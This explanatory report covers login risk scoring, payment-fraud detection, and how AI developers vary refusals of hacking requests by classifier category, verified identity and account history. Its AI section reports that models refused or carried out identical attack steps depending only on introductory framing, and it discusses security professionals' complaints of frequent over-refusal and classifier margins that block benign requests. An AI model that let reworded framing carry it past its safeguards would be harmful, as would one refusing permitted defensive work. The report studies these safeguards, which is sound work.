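A rule that flagged any login from a new country would have caught 99% of the botnet's attempts but only about 7% of the compromised accounts. LinkedIn's defenses already used the country as a signal, and the compromised accounts had got past them. The new score used only the IP address and user agent string. With a threshold that flagged 10% of honest logins, it caught 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the compromised accounts. That is a big improvement for the accounts that matter most, but checking one honest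 login in ten is a lot, and Freeman and colleagues chose the 10% arbitrarily.

Wiefling and colleagues wanted to know how often a particular honest user would face a check. Their 2021 data came from 780 medical students who logged in to a learning website 9,555 times over 1.8 years. Most of them lived in the same city, which made them hard to tell apart. The site had no known attacks, so the researchers simulated three kinds of attacker, all of whom had the victim's password:

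- The naive attacker logs in from a random address anywhere in the world with a popular browser.
- The VPN attacker also knows the victim's country and uses an address there.
- The targeted attacker knows the victim's city, browser and device.

They replayed the logins in order and counted an attacker as blocked if the score exceeded the threshold, although an attacker who could pass the step-up check would still get in. The median student faced one check in the first 12 logins when the threshold blocked 99% of targeted attackers, and two when it blocked 99.5%. Blocking naive attackers required no checks on the median student.

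In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger service, the login system of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor. The system had 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts in about a year, including many real attacks. It required more checks than the smaller service to reach the same level of protection.

| Targeted attackers blocked | Checks in 12 logins, medical students | Checks in 12 logins, Telenor |
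|---|---|---|
| About 99.9% | 5 | 8 |
| About 99.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 3 |
| 98% | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary two-factor authentication would require 12 checks, so users face considerably fewer checks in every row except perhaps Telenor's first. Less sophisticated attackers were also far more common. About 97% of the attacks the researchers identified at Telenor came from outside the victim's country, and blocking 98% of naive attackers required only one check in 12 logins for the median user.

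The results for targeted attackers are less convincing than they look. The Telenor simulation gave these attackers Norwegian addresses and the browsers that appeared most often in failed logins, which is a guess at what a victim might use. Telenor's security team had also confirmed 87 real takeovers, which Wiefling and colleagues replayed as a fourth attacker model, the "very targeted attacker". With two checks in 12 logins, the score caught 68 of the 87, or 78%. Catching 72 took seven checks in 12 logins, and catching 78 took a check at every login. The sample is small and leaves out any takeover that nobody noticed, but 78% is probably a better guide than 99% to how the score performs against someone who has studied the victim.

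### New and infrequent users

The score depends on the user's history, and a new account has none. Freeman and colleagues say their model "is not designed to protect accounts that have no login history", and they tested it only on accounts with at least one earlier login. They suggest that a site might also treat any login after a long absence as suspicious.

At the students' website, the system needed only one earlier login to block 99.45% of targeted attackers while keeping checks below half of all logins. At Telenor, it needed eight earlier logins to block 99.5%. But Telenor users logged in only 3.8 times on average during the study, and the median user logged in twice, so most users never logged in enough for the system to finish learning what was normal for them. The 12-login figures in the table describe an unusually active Telenor customer.

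Infrequent users have a similar problem, because browsers update and addresses change between visits. With a threshold that blocked 99% of targeted attackers, the average daily user faced a check every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less often faced one almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues estimate that to give people who logged in less than once a month the same experience as daily users, Telenor would have to lower the share of attackers blocked from 99.5% to 97%, which would let through six times as many attackers.

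For new users, this mostly means extra checks rather than weaker protection. At LinkedIn, the score caught 75% of compromised accounts among members with fewer than eight logins and 77% among the rest. An extra check is a minor nuisance for people who can still use the phone number or email address on file. People who return after months away may have lost access to it, and Wiefling and colleagues warn that they may fail the check.

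Scores fall as a user's history grows, for honest users and attackers alike, so a single threshold is too strict at first or too lenient later. One possible fix is a threshold that changes with the length of the history. Wiefling and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of 100,000 honest logins and set the threshold along it. The median user then never faced checks at more than half of logins, even with over 99.5% of targeted attackers blocked. That blocking rate is an average across all accounts, so it could hide weaker protection for the newest ones.

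A longer history doesn't help if the system's definition of normal behavior is wrong for the place. In rural Myanmar, people rely on staff in phone shops to set up their accounts, so many new accounts come from the same connection. To a system designed around Western habits, this looks like a fraudster creating accounts in bulk. The way a person opens an account can also affect later logins. In *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, Makowski and Pöhn (2023) found that Google's response to an unusual login depended on how they had created the account.

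### Small changes with large effects

Many systems use a simpler score than Freeman's. OpenAM, a free login program, counts how many of a login's signals exactly match an earlier login by the same user. With three signals, the score has only four possible values, so a tiny change in the threshold can change the result for every login with one of those values. Such a change cut the share of targeted attackers blocked at the students' website from 98.3% to 74.7%, and the share of VPN attackers blocked at Telenor from 96% to 53%. Freeman's score has many more possible values, and a similar change at Telenor made little difference.

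But Freeman's score is sensitive to other settings. Freeman and colleagues' first version of smoothing allowed for only one unseen address in each group, so a login from a completely new country looked only about twice as unlikely as one from the user's most common provider. Allowing for as many unseen addresses as known ones raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 88%, with 10% of honest logins flagged in both cases. An operator who copied the formula correctly but used the first version of smoothing would miss more than half the attacks, and nothing in the site's normal operation would reveal the mistake.

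Evidence about past attacks can make login scoring better or worse. When Freeman and colleagues removed the reputation term, the share of compromised accounts they caught fell from 77% to 60%. For simulated attackers who had copied the victim's user agent string and country, the share fell from 74% to 19%. At Telenor, adding a similar term increased the number of checks for every attacker model. Wiefling and colleagues think attackers there used popular browsers, which made honest users of those browsers look suspicious too.

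The difference probably comes from the quality of the records. LinkedIn had an internal system that rated addresses and browsers for abuse. The Telenor researchers used counts of failed logins, which must also include honest users' mistyped passwords.

Privacy rules can also interfere with the settings, because they encourage sites to delete old data. When Wiefling and colleagues kept less than six months of Telenor's login history, daily users faced a check at almost every login under the strictest thresholds. Three months of history was enough against naive attackers.

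### Current guidance and newer models

NIST's current guidelines, from July 2025, only permit risk-based authentication, although Wiefling and colleagues described NIST as recommending it. The guidelines require a service to disable a password or other credential after at most 100 failed attempts in a row, so an attacker can lock out the owner by failing on purpose. One optional way to reduce this risk is to compare the login's IP address, location, timing and browser with the user's normal pattern. A service may also keep monitoring the user after login, using signals such as typing rhythm, but it must assess the privacy risks first.

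Research has moved toward machine learning. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found that a third of the studies it covered calculated a risk score in real time, typically with a model trained on labeled examples. Wiefling and colleagues had tried several machine-learning methods on the Telenor data and rejected them, partly because the average user had logged in four times, which gave the models too little to learn from.

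*A hybrid machine learning and explainable AI framework for optimizing risk-based authentication* (Sasikumar and Nagarajan, 2026) reports much better results on the artificial copy of the Telenor data that Wiefling's team released for research. The system combined three kinds of model and reached 97.77% accuracy. It was correct in 99.41% of the cases it flagged, and it flagged 98.04% of the cases it should have.

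These figures don't show that the system would work on a real site. If all three are correct and describe the same class of login, that class made up about 88% of the test cases. By comparison, 87 of 12.5 million successful logins at Telenor were confirmed takeovers. Sasikumar and Nagarajan also split the logins at random, so the model could learn from later logins and be tested on earlier ones, whereas Freeman and Wiefling tested theirs in chronological order. The inputs Sasikumar and Nagarajan list describe the login but not the user's history, so the model learns what takeovers look like in general and can't detect whether a login is unusual for a particular user.

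The error rates imply that the system misjudges 2% to 4% of honest logins, depending on which class the figures describe. Applied to Telenor's successful logins, that would mean about 250,000 to 500,000 false alarms in a year with 87 confirmed takeovers.

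## How a payment is scored

A bank knows the amount of each payment it approves, so it can set its threshold in money, whereas a website can rarely tell how much harm it will do by letting an impostor log in. The bank also hears about many of its mistakes, because cardholders complain.

### From checkout to dispute

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy an €800 television online. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe five layers of control for such a payment, based on their industrial partner's system.

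The first layer is the payment terminal, which checks whether the card is active, whether there have been too many attempts, and whether the purchase fits the balance and spending limit. The second layer is a set of blocking rules that investigators write by hand. One rule might refuse any online payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules have to be fast, so they use only the facts in the request. They also have to be very precise, because each mistake turns away a paying customer. The television purchase passes both layers within moments, and the shop gets its approval.

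This system calculates a risk score only after that. It adds signals from the cardholder's history, such as her average spending, the number of payments she has made that day and the places where she last used the card. In the third layer, scoring rules written by investigators assign points to known patterns. For example, a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent might score 0.95. In the fourth layer, a statistical model trained on past payments estimates the probability of fraud from all the signals.

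The fifth layer is the investigators, who get the payments with the highest scores. If the television payment is near the top of the list, an investigator phones the cardholder, learns that she didn't make it, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. The television payment has already gone through, so blocking the card mainly prevents the next fraud. If the payment is too far down the list, nobody looks at it until the cardholder reads her statement weeks later and disputes the charge. The shop then has to give the money back.

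Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, can block a payment based on a model's score. The model uses thousands of signals. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk about Stripe's system, Michael Manapat mentions some of them, such as whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card and how often the card was declined in the past day. Blocking a payment can keep the shop from losing goods to a thief, but it also means that Stripe never finds out whether the buyer was one.

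### A threshold in euros

Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if a fraud goes through, and *C* the cost of troubling an honest customer. Approving the payment has an expected cost of *pL*. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the trouble is wasted only if the customer is honest. The bank should therefore intervene when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

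Suppose the model estimates a 2% probability of fraud, and troubling an honest customer costs €10. The expected cost of intervening is then 0.98 × €10 = €9.80. For a €200 payment, the expected fraud loss is €4, so the bank should let it through. For an €800 payment, the expected loss is €16, so the bank should intervene. Both payments are equally suspicious, but they fall on opposite sides of the break-even amount, €490.

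| Amount | Probability of fraud at which the bank should intervene |
|---|---|
| €20 | 33% |
| €200 | 4.8% |
| €800 | 1.2% |
| €5,000 | 0.2% |

How strictly the system treats a payment therefore depends on the amount at stake as well as on how suspicious the payment looks. A customer who bought €200 headphones without trouble may have trouble buying an €800 television, even if she behaves the same way both times.

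The formula assumes that intervening always stops the fraud. If a check stops only half of frauds, the expected saving on the €800 payment falls to €8, and the check is no longer worth its cost.

The threshold also depends on whether *C* is constant. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud in Brazil, assumes that blocking an honest payment costs R$50 plus 2% of the amount. If the cost were fixed, the threshold would fall toward zero as payments got larger, and the bank would intervene in almost every very large payment. With the simulator's cost, the threshold never falls below about 2%, and a payment with a 2% chance of fraud goes through unless it exceeds R$122,500. Both costs are guesses, and a bank that has never measured the cost of a wrongful block has little basis for choosing between them.

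A bank whose investigators phone cardholders is also limited by their time. If they can check 100 cards a day, the threshold is in effect the hundredth-highest card score that day, so whether they check a payment depends on what else arrived. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object to cost-based training for this reason, because it favors false alarms over missed frauds, while investigators need alerts that are usually right.

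### Who bears the loss

According to the EBA and ECB, payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion. Most of it involved cards or credit transfers (payments sent directly from one account to another).

| 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €1.3 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Change from 2023 | +4% | +24% |
| Fraud as a share of all payments, by value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
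| Average fraudulent payment | €76 | €2,155 |
| Share of losses borne by customers | 38% | about 85% |

Whether a bank should block a payment can depend on whose losses it counts. A transfer of €2,155 with a 2% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €43, far more than the €9.80 cost of intervening. But if the bank counts only the 15% of losses that customers don't bear, its expected loss is about €6.50, and it should let the transfer through. Rules about who reimburses victims can therefore change which payments a bank blocks.

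About 83% of card fraud by value was in remote payments. Card fraud rates were about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. Inside the area, the law generally requires a second proof of identity for electronic payments, although providers may skip it for some remote payments as long as their measured fraud rate stays low. The difference in fraud rates suggests that the second proof works, but payments leaving the area probably differ in other ways too.

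A second proof of identity doesn't help much when a fraudster tricks the account's owner into making the payment. This kind of fraud made up 74% of credit transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The device, location and password may all be genuine. Even a phone call may fail, since the victim will confirm that she meant to pay. The EBA (2025), which announced these figures, said that this kind of fraud will require new countermeasures.

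### Rare, late and missing outcomes

A fraud model learns from past payments whose outcomes are known, which is difficult for three reasons. The first is that fraud is rare. Stripe's *How we built it* puts the rate at about 1 in 1,000 payments, and about 0.2% of the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied were fraudulent. A model that labelled all of those payments genuine would be right about 99.8% of the time.

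Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dealt with this by training the model on all the frauds and a small random sample of the genuine payments, with equal numbers of each. This helps the model rank payments but inflates its scores. If half the training payments are fraudulent but only 0.2% of payments are in practice, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a fraud probability of about 1.8%. A bank that put 0.9 into the cost formula would intervene in payments as small as €2.

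The second difficulty is that correct labels arrive late. They usually take longer to arrive for genuine payments than for frauds, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains. Stripe used only training data that was at least 60 days old. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" and estimates that confirming a suspected problem with a model can take six months or more.

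Delayed labels are a problem because fraud and honest spending both change over time, which is called drift. Fraudsters try new methods, and honest people shop differently during the holidays. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), banks mostly notice drift when the model's error rate rises. But they can't measure the error rate until the labels arrive, and losses continue in the meantime.

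The third difficulty is that Stripe never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. Manapat gives the example of a model trained on payments from 2013 and used to block every payment that scored above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model in the same way on payments from 2014, and it was much worse. The first model had blocked the frauds it recognized, so most of the obvious examples were missing from the second model's training data. Manapat says that fraudsters also adapt, but that this didn't explain such a large drop.

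This problem is smaller in the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, because its model scores payments after they are approved, and investigators find out whether the ones it flags were fraudulent. Only the system's blocking rules stop payments before anyone can find out. Blocking on the model's score would prevent more fraud now but leave less data for training the next model.

### A test on 75 million payments

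Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online card payments by European cardholders, from 2013 and from 2014–15, to test ways of handling fraud labels that arrive late. Each model picked the 100 most suspicious cards every day, and the researchers measured how many had a fraudulent payment. In the version below, the labels for most payments arrived after 15 days, but investigators' answers about the 100 cards arrived immediately.

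| What the model learned from | Cards correctly flagged, 2013 | Cards correctly flagged, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| One early batch of payments, never updated | 20% | 23% |
| Payments at least 15 days old, updated daily | 24% | 24% |
| The older payments and investigators' answers, pooled | 25% | 25% |
| All payments from the last 15 days, correctly labeled | 27% | 31% |
| Investigators' answers only | 35% | 36% |
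| Separate models for older payments and investigators' answers, averaged | 38% | 38% |

Updating the model every day with old labels helped surprisingly little, and in the 2014–15 data it was barely better than never updating. The investigators' answers helped much more, but only when a separate model was trained on them. When they were pooled with the old payments, they had little effect because the old payments far outnumbered them.

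The fourth row shows an ideal that no bank can achieve, since someone would have to check every payment. The model trained only on investigators' answers still did better than the ideal model, because it had learned from the payments that look most like fraud, which are the ones it had to tell apart. It was worse at ranking payments in general. In a version of the test with a seven-day delay, it ranked a random fraud above a random genuine payment 87% of the time in the 2014–15 data, compared with 96% for the ideal model.

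Giving recent answers extra weight is now a standard fix. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues gave the two models equal weight and found that adjusting the weights daily hardly helped. When they created sudden drift by joining months far apart, the share of cards correctly flagged fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model trained on older payments.

A hit rate of 38% is far better than the 1% in the earlier example, where a detector flags everything above a threshold. The model can reach 38% because it only has to find 100 cards a day. Any fraud on cards ranked below the top 100 goes ahead unless the cardholder notices it.

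### Letting suspected fraud through

A company can make up for missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the payments that its system would otherwise block. Manapat explains the method with invented numbers. Out of 1,000,000 payments, 100,000 score above the threshold of 50. The company lets 5% of these through, or 5,000, and waits. If 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, the model's precision is about 80%.

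Each payment in the sample represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so the 4,000 frauds in it represent about 80,000. If another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through, there were about 90,000 in all, and the model flagged about 89% of them. Without the sample, the company would know only about the 10,000 frauds the model missed. The next model can also train on the sample, with each payment counted 20 times.

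A uniform 5% is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and the company learns little by approving it. Manapat therefore prefers to lower the probability of approval as the score rises, letting through many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 10,000 at the top. Each approved payment then counts as one divided by its probability of approval, so a payment with a probability of 0.2 counts as five. The company can use the same data to estimate the effect of moving the threshold to 62 before changing anything for customers.

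When Stripe tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90 days, the very large weights made the estimates jump around, because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could enter or leave the window. The method also assumes that payments are independent, which isn't true when a thief tries the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to approve or block all the payments in a session together.

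The other drawback is that the frauds in the sample are real. At the European average of €76, the 4,000 frauds in the example would cost about €304,000. Manapat suggests setting a monthly budget for such losses. That is reasonable when the worst outcome of each experiment is lost merchandise, such as a television, but only an operator that can tolerate the harm it lets through can use this method.

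### Fraudsters who respond to the model

Tests on past payments assume that the fraudster doesn't react to the detector. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) instead simulated a fraudster that learned by seeing which payments succeeded, but couldn't see inside the detector. They tested it against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network. In an artificial set of payments, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary fraud and the neural network caught 81%.

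The two models performed very differently against the adaptive fraudster. When the histories of the card and the shop were hidden from the fraudster, 28% of 4,000 attempts got past the random forest and 97% got past the neural network. When the fraudster controlled every signal, 75% got past the random forest. So a bank can't infer from a model's record on past fraud how well it will stop someone who is studying it. Signals that the fraudster can't set, such as the card's history, can make a model much harder to get past.

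The protection was weaker on a set of real European payments, where even a fraudster who controlled a quarter of the signals got 64% or more of 4,000 attempts past the random forest. That data is anonymized, so Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which signals the fraudster controlled. Their detector was much simpler than a bank's, with no investigators, and they trained it on equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a real bank, but the gap between the two models is a good reason to run this kind of test. Keeping the model secret may not help much, since *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that attacks developed on one card-fraud model can work on others.

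When investigators recognize a new fraud pattern, such as a run of small test payments, they can write a rule against it immediately, whereas a model first needs a batch of labeled examples. But rules catch only the patterns that someone has already noticed, and different experts write different ones, so banks combine them with learned scores. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system used by an online retailer that keeps changing how much weight it gives each fraud indicator as fraudsters adapt, and can adjust when the number of available investigators changes. Losses fell visibly after the retailer introduced it, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

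*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches using a large language model. One AI agent scores each payment from recent activity and never changes. A second reviews the first agent's confirmed mistakes and proposes corrections, and a conventional program accepts only those the evidence supports. On real payment data, the system did better than the first agent alone on every measure and caught an emerging burst of fraud. It also scored higher than a conventional model that was periodically retrained, but the paper reports only a difference in point estimates, which could be partly chance. The second agent still can't learn from a mistake until the labels arrive.

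## How AI systems now vary what they refuse

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's record of confirmed frauds to train a risk score on, so they rely more on written rules about which facts should make a model more or less willing to help. These facts may concern the request, the user's verified identity, the account's history, or what the user says about herself. The most detailed rules cover hacking, because people who defend computer systems need much the same help as people who attack them.

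### What the request asks for

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After redeploying the model in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its hacking classifiers are supposed to tell apart. In that list, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

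| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
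| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow |

The prohibited techniques help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of them, such as methods of hiding from security software, but it blocks them because they are common in real attacks. High-risk dual use is harder to judge because a professional tester and a criminal may take exactly the same steps. The difference is who is doing the work and whether the system's owner agreed to it. A classifier that reads only the request can't determine either, so Anthropic chose to block the whole category.

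The classifier also makes mistakes near the boundaries, so Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by setting the threshold low enough to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and also chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, the next version, because that model was better at hacking. The payment formula supports this choice, since a larger possible loss justifies intervening at a lower probability. But Anthropic's explanation includes no figures for the loss or the probability, so outsiders can't tell whether the margin is the right size.

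One of the rules depends on what other companies' models can do. In July, Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find only the software flaws that other widely available models could find, reasoning that a model adds little danger by finding what an attacker could find anyway. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it then would have given attackers a great advantage, but today every scanner detects it. A rule like this has to change as rival models improve. By October 2026 Anthropic had relaxed the rule, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the new model can search for flaws but still can't write exploits for them.

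The categories describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, which may differ from what users experience. The July list counts reverse-engineering malware as benign. But in October 2026, an early version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned security professionals that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

### What happens to a flagged request

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, the request usually falls back to another model. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026, Claude Opus 5 took over flagged requests about biology and chemistry, and the older Opus 4.8 took over those about hacking. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation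 and can trigger the classifier again.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops.

Fallback to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the model's skill. Axios explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk hacking tasks, and Anthropic makes a similar point about Opus 5 and biology. An honest user with an easy question may hardly notice the difference, while someone who wants expert help with an attack loses most of that help. Fallback is much less useful when even a mediocre answer would be dangerous, so Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

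### Scoring the substance of a request

Anthropic's categories are mostly lists of activities. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue that such lists are too crude and that users' stated purposes are too unreliable. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductory text. Both requests were for the same actions, which included collecting files likely to contain passwords and deleting activity logs. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

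Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose rating each request on five dimensions:

- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the model would complete by answering, from almost nothing to nearly all of it.
- **Offensive risk** is how much harm the attack could do if the user meant harm.
- **Technical complexity** is how much expertise the answer contains, from what a novice knows to what someone learns in ten or more years of security work.
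- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or her organization.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people make such a request.

To develop these dimensions, security experts rated a collection of requests while deliberately ignoring the user's stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests that seemed alike but deserved different treatment, and revised the dimensions until the ratings separated them. In one pair, the user wants a program to start automatically on a Windows computer in one request and on Cisco network equipment in the other. Three widely used classifications of cyberattacks treat these requests as identical.

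| Dimension | Windows computer | Cisco network device |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Apprentice | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

An organization needs a policy to turn the ratings into decisions about what a model should refuse, such as a decision tree that checks the dimensions in order. The strictest example policy from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse both requests in the table, including the one that honest Windows administrators often make. Their more permissive policy uses all five dimensions. The advantage of the framework is that two companies can agree on the ratings and argue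 openly about the policy.

A policy needs the ratio of harmful requests to honest ones, as in the calculation of a detector's precision, and the frequency dimension supplies only half of that. Suppose ten administrators a year make an unusual request and no attacker ever does. The framework would treat the request's rarity as a weak sign of malice, but refusing it would prevent no harm. Linder and colleagues mention the frequency of illegitimate use as a possible sixth property, but it seems necessary.

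The framework is also far from ready to use. Linder and colleagues relied on human experts for the ratings and have no automatic way to produce them. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill a task required. Because the framework rates each request alone, it can miss a harmful project that someone has divided into harmless-looking requests.

### Checking who is asking

OpenAI began to vary its refusals of hacking requests by the user's identity on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. The programme let users who passed a check do more security work with fewer interruptions.

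OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses sample requests to compare the three levels of access available by May 7, 2026. A user first asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the flaw. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to run it on. The user then asks for a test against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialists, builds the tool and tries it on the practice server.

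Nothing in the second request shows that the user has permission to attack that website. OpenAI has verified her identity, but it relies largely on her promise to target only systems that she owns or has permission to test.

On August 10, 2026, OpenAI divided access under Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of these professionals had complained about frequent refusals before the change. Daybreak Blue removed the external checks that screened hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to refuse less.

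OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the external checks barely changed Sol's completion rate because the model itself still refused the requests. A developer who wants to give verified users more help may therefore have to train a different model as well as turn off a filter. The results are weak evidence about Blue's value for ordinary defensive work, since the test included only the hardest cases. The test also measured willingness to help, without penalizing a model for helping criminals.

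### More capable models require more trust

The tiers no longer correspond to a fixed set of models. OpenAI described the arrangement as follows on November 30, 2026.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
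| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

In the second row, a Blue user can get fewer refusals if her organization also has Red approval. An older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is still available, but only to customers who already had access. The same identity check reduces refusals less as models improve. A user with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

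After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users must also turn on a switch, off by default, before making a request. API requests generally have to specify the tier. The Codex switch lets a security engineer work under standard safeguards and relax them only when she needs to, whereas the "risk knob" in the NSA's old prototype changed the policy for a whole network.

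Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, turn on a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security, and use a physical security key. A login credential stored on a phone isn't enough. OpenAI first said it would require the key from September 1, 2026, but later gave existing users until October 1. Anyone who turns off the stricter setting can lose access and have to prove their identity again.

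For organizations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a check on the business followed by a review of its suitability. Red also requires single sign-on, which makes employees log in through their employer's system. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These requirements exist because an identity check verifies the person who applied, but a thief who takes over that person's account gets the same permissions.

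The identity check can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked some users to apply again.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

In April 2026, Anthropic promised a verification programme for security professionals in a footnote to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The first version had a single level of access. On October 6, 2026, the company replaced it with a three-level version, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

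| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

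Applicants must provide stronger evidence for each higher tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs proof of its work, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

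Some of this verified context is still only claimed. Organizations attest to their own security measures, which for the upper two tiers include background checks on staff. An in-house testing team also confirms that someone with authority will approve each test in advance. These promises give Anthropic grounds to withdraw access later, but the model can't use them to tell an authorized test from an unauthorized one.

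Anthropic also considers where its help might end up. In October 2026 it said it might reject an organization because someone could force that organization to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest applicant can therefore be rejected because of its customers or its country's laws.

Some hard limits apply to every tier. They cover mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, even if it would otherwise be harmless.

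Verified users get access to Mythos rather than a more permissive Fable. In the November 2026 release, the two were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Verified users can also use some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions.

Access for biologists followed more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, set up with the US government, while Fable still blocked professional biology. By November, researchers could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The announcement of Mythos 5.2 mentions vetting but doesn't specify what a biologist has to prove.

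### What the account's history suggests

A developer can also estimate facts it hasn't checked. On January 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, which include the account's age, the hours the user is active, her habits over time and the age she gave. By November 2026, the system could also use the general topics she discussed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

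If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces her exposure to material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and dangerous viral challenges. It does the same when the evidence is incomplete or the prediction is uncertain. An adult whom the model misjudges can prove her age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting her age.

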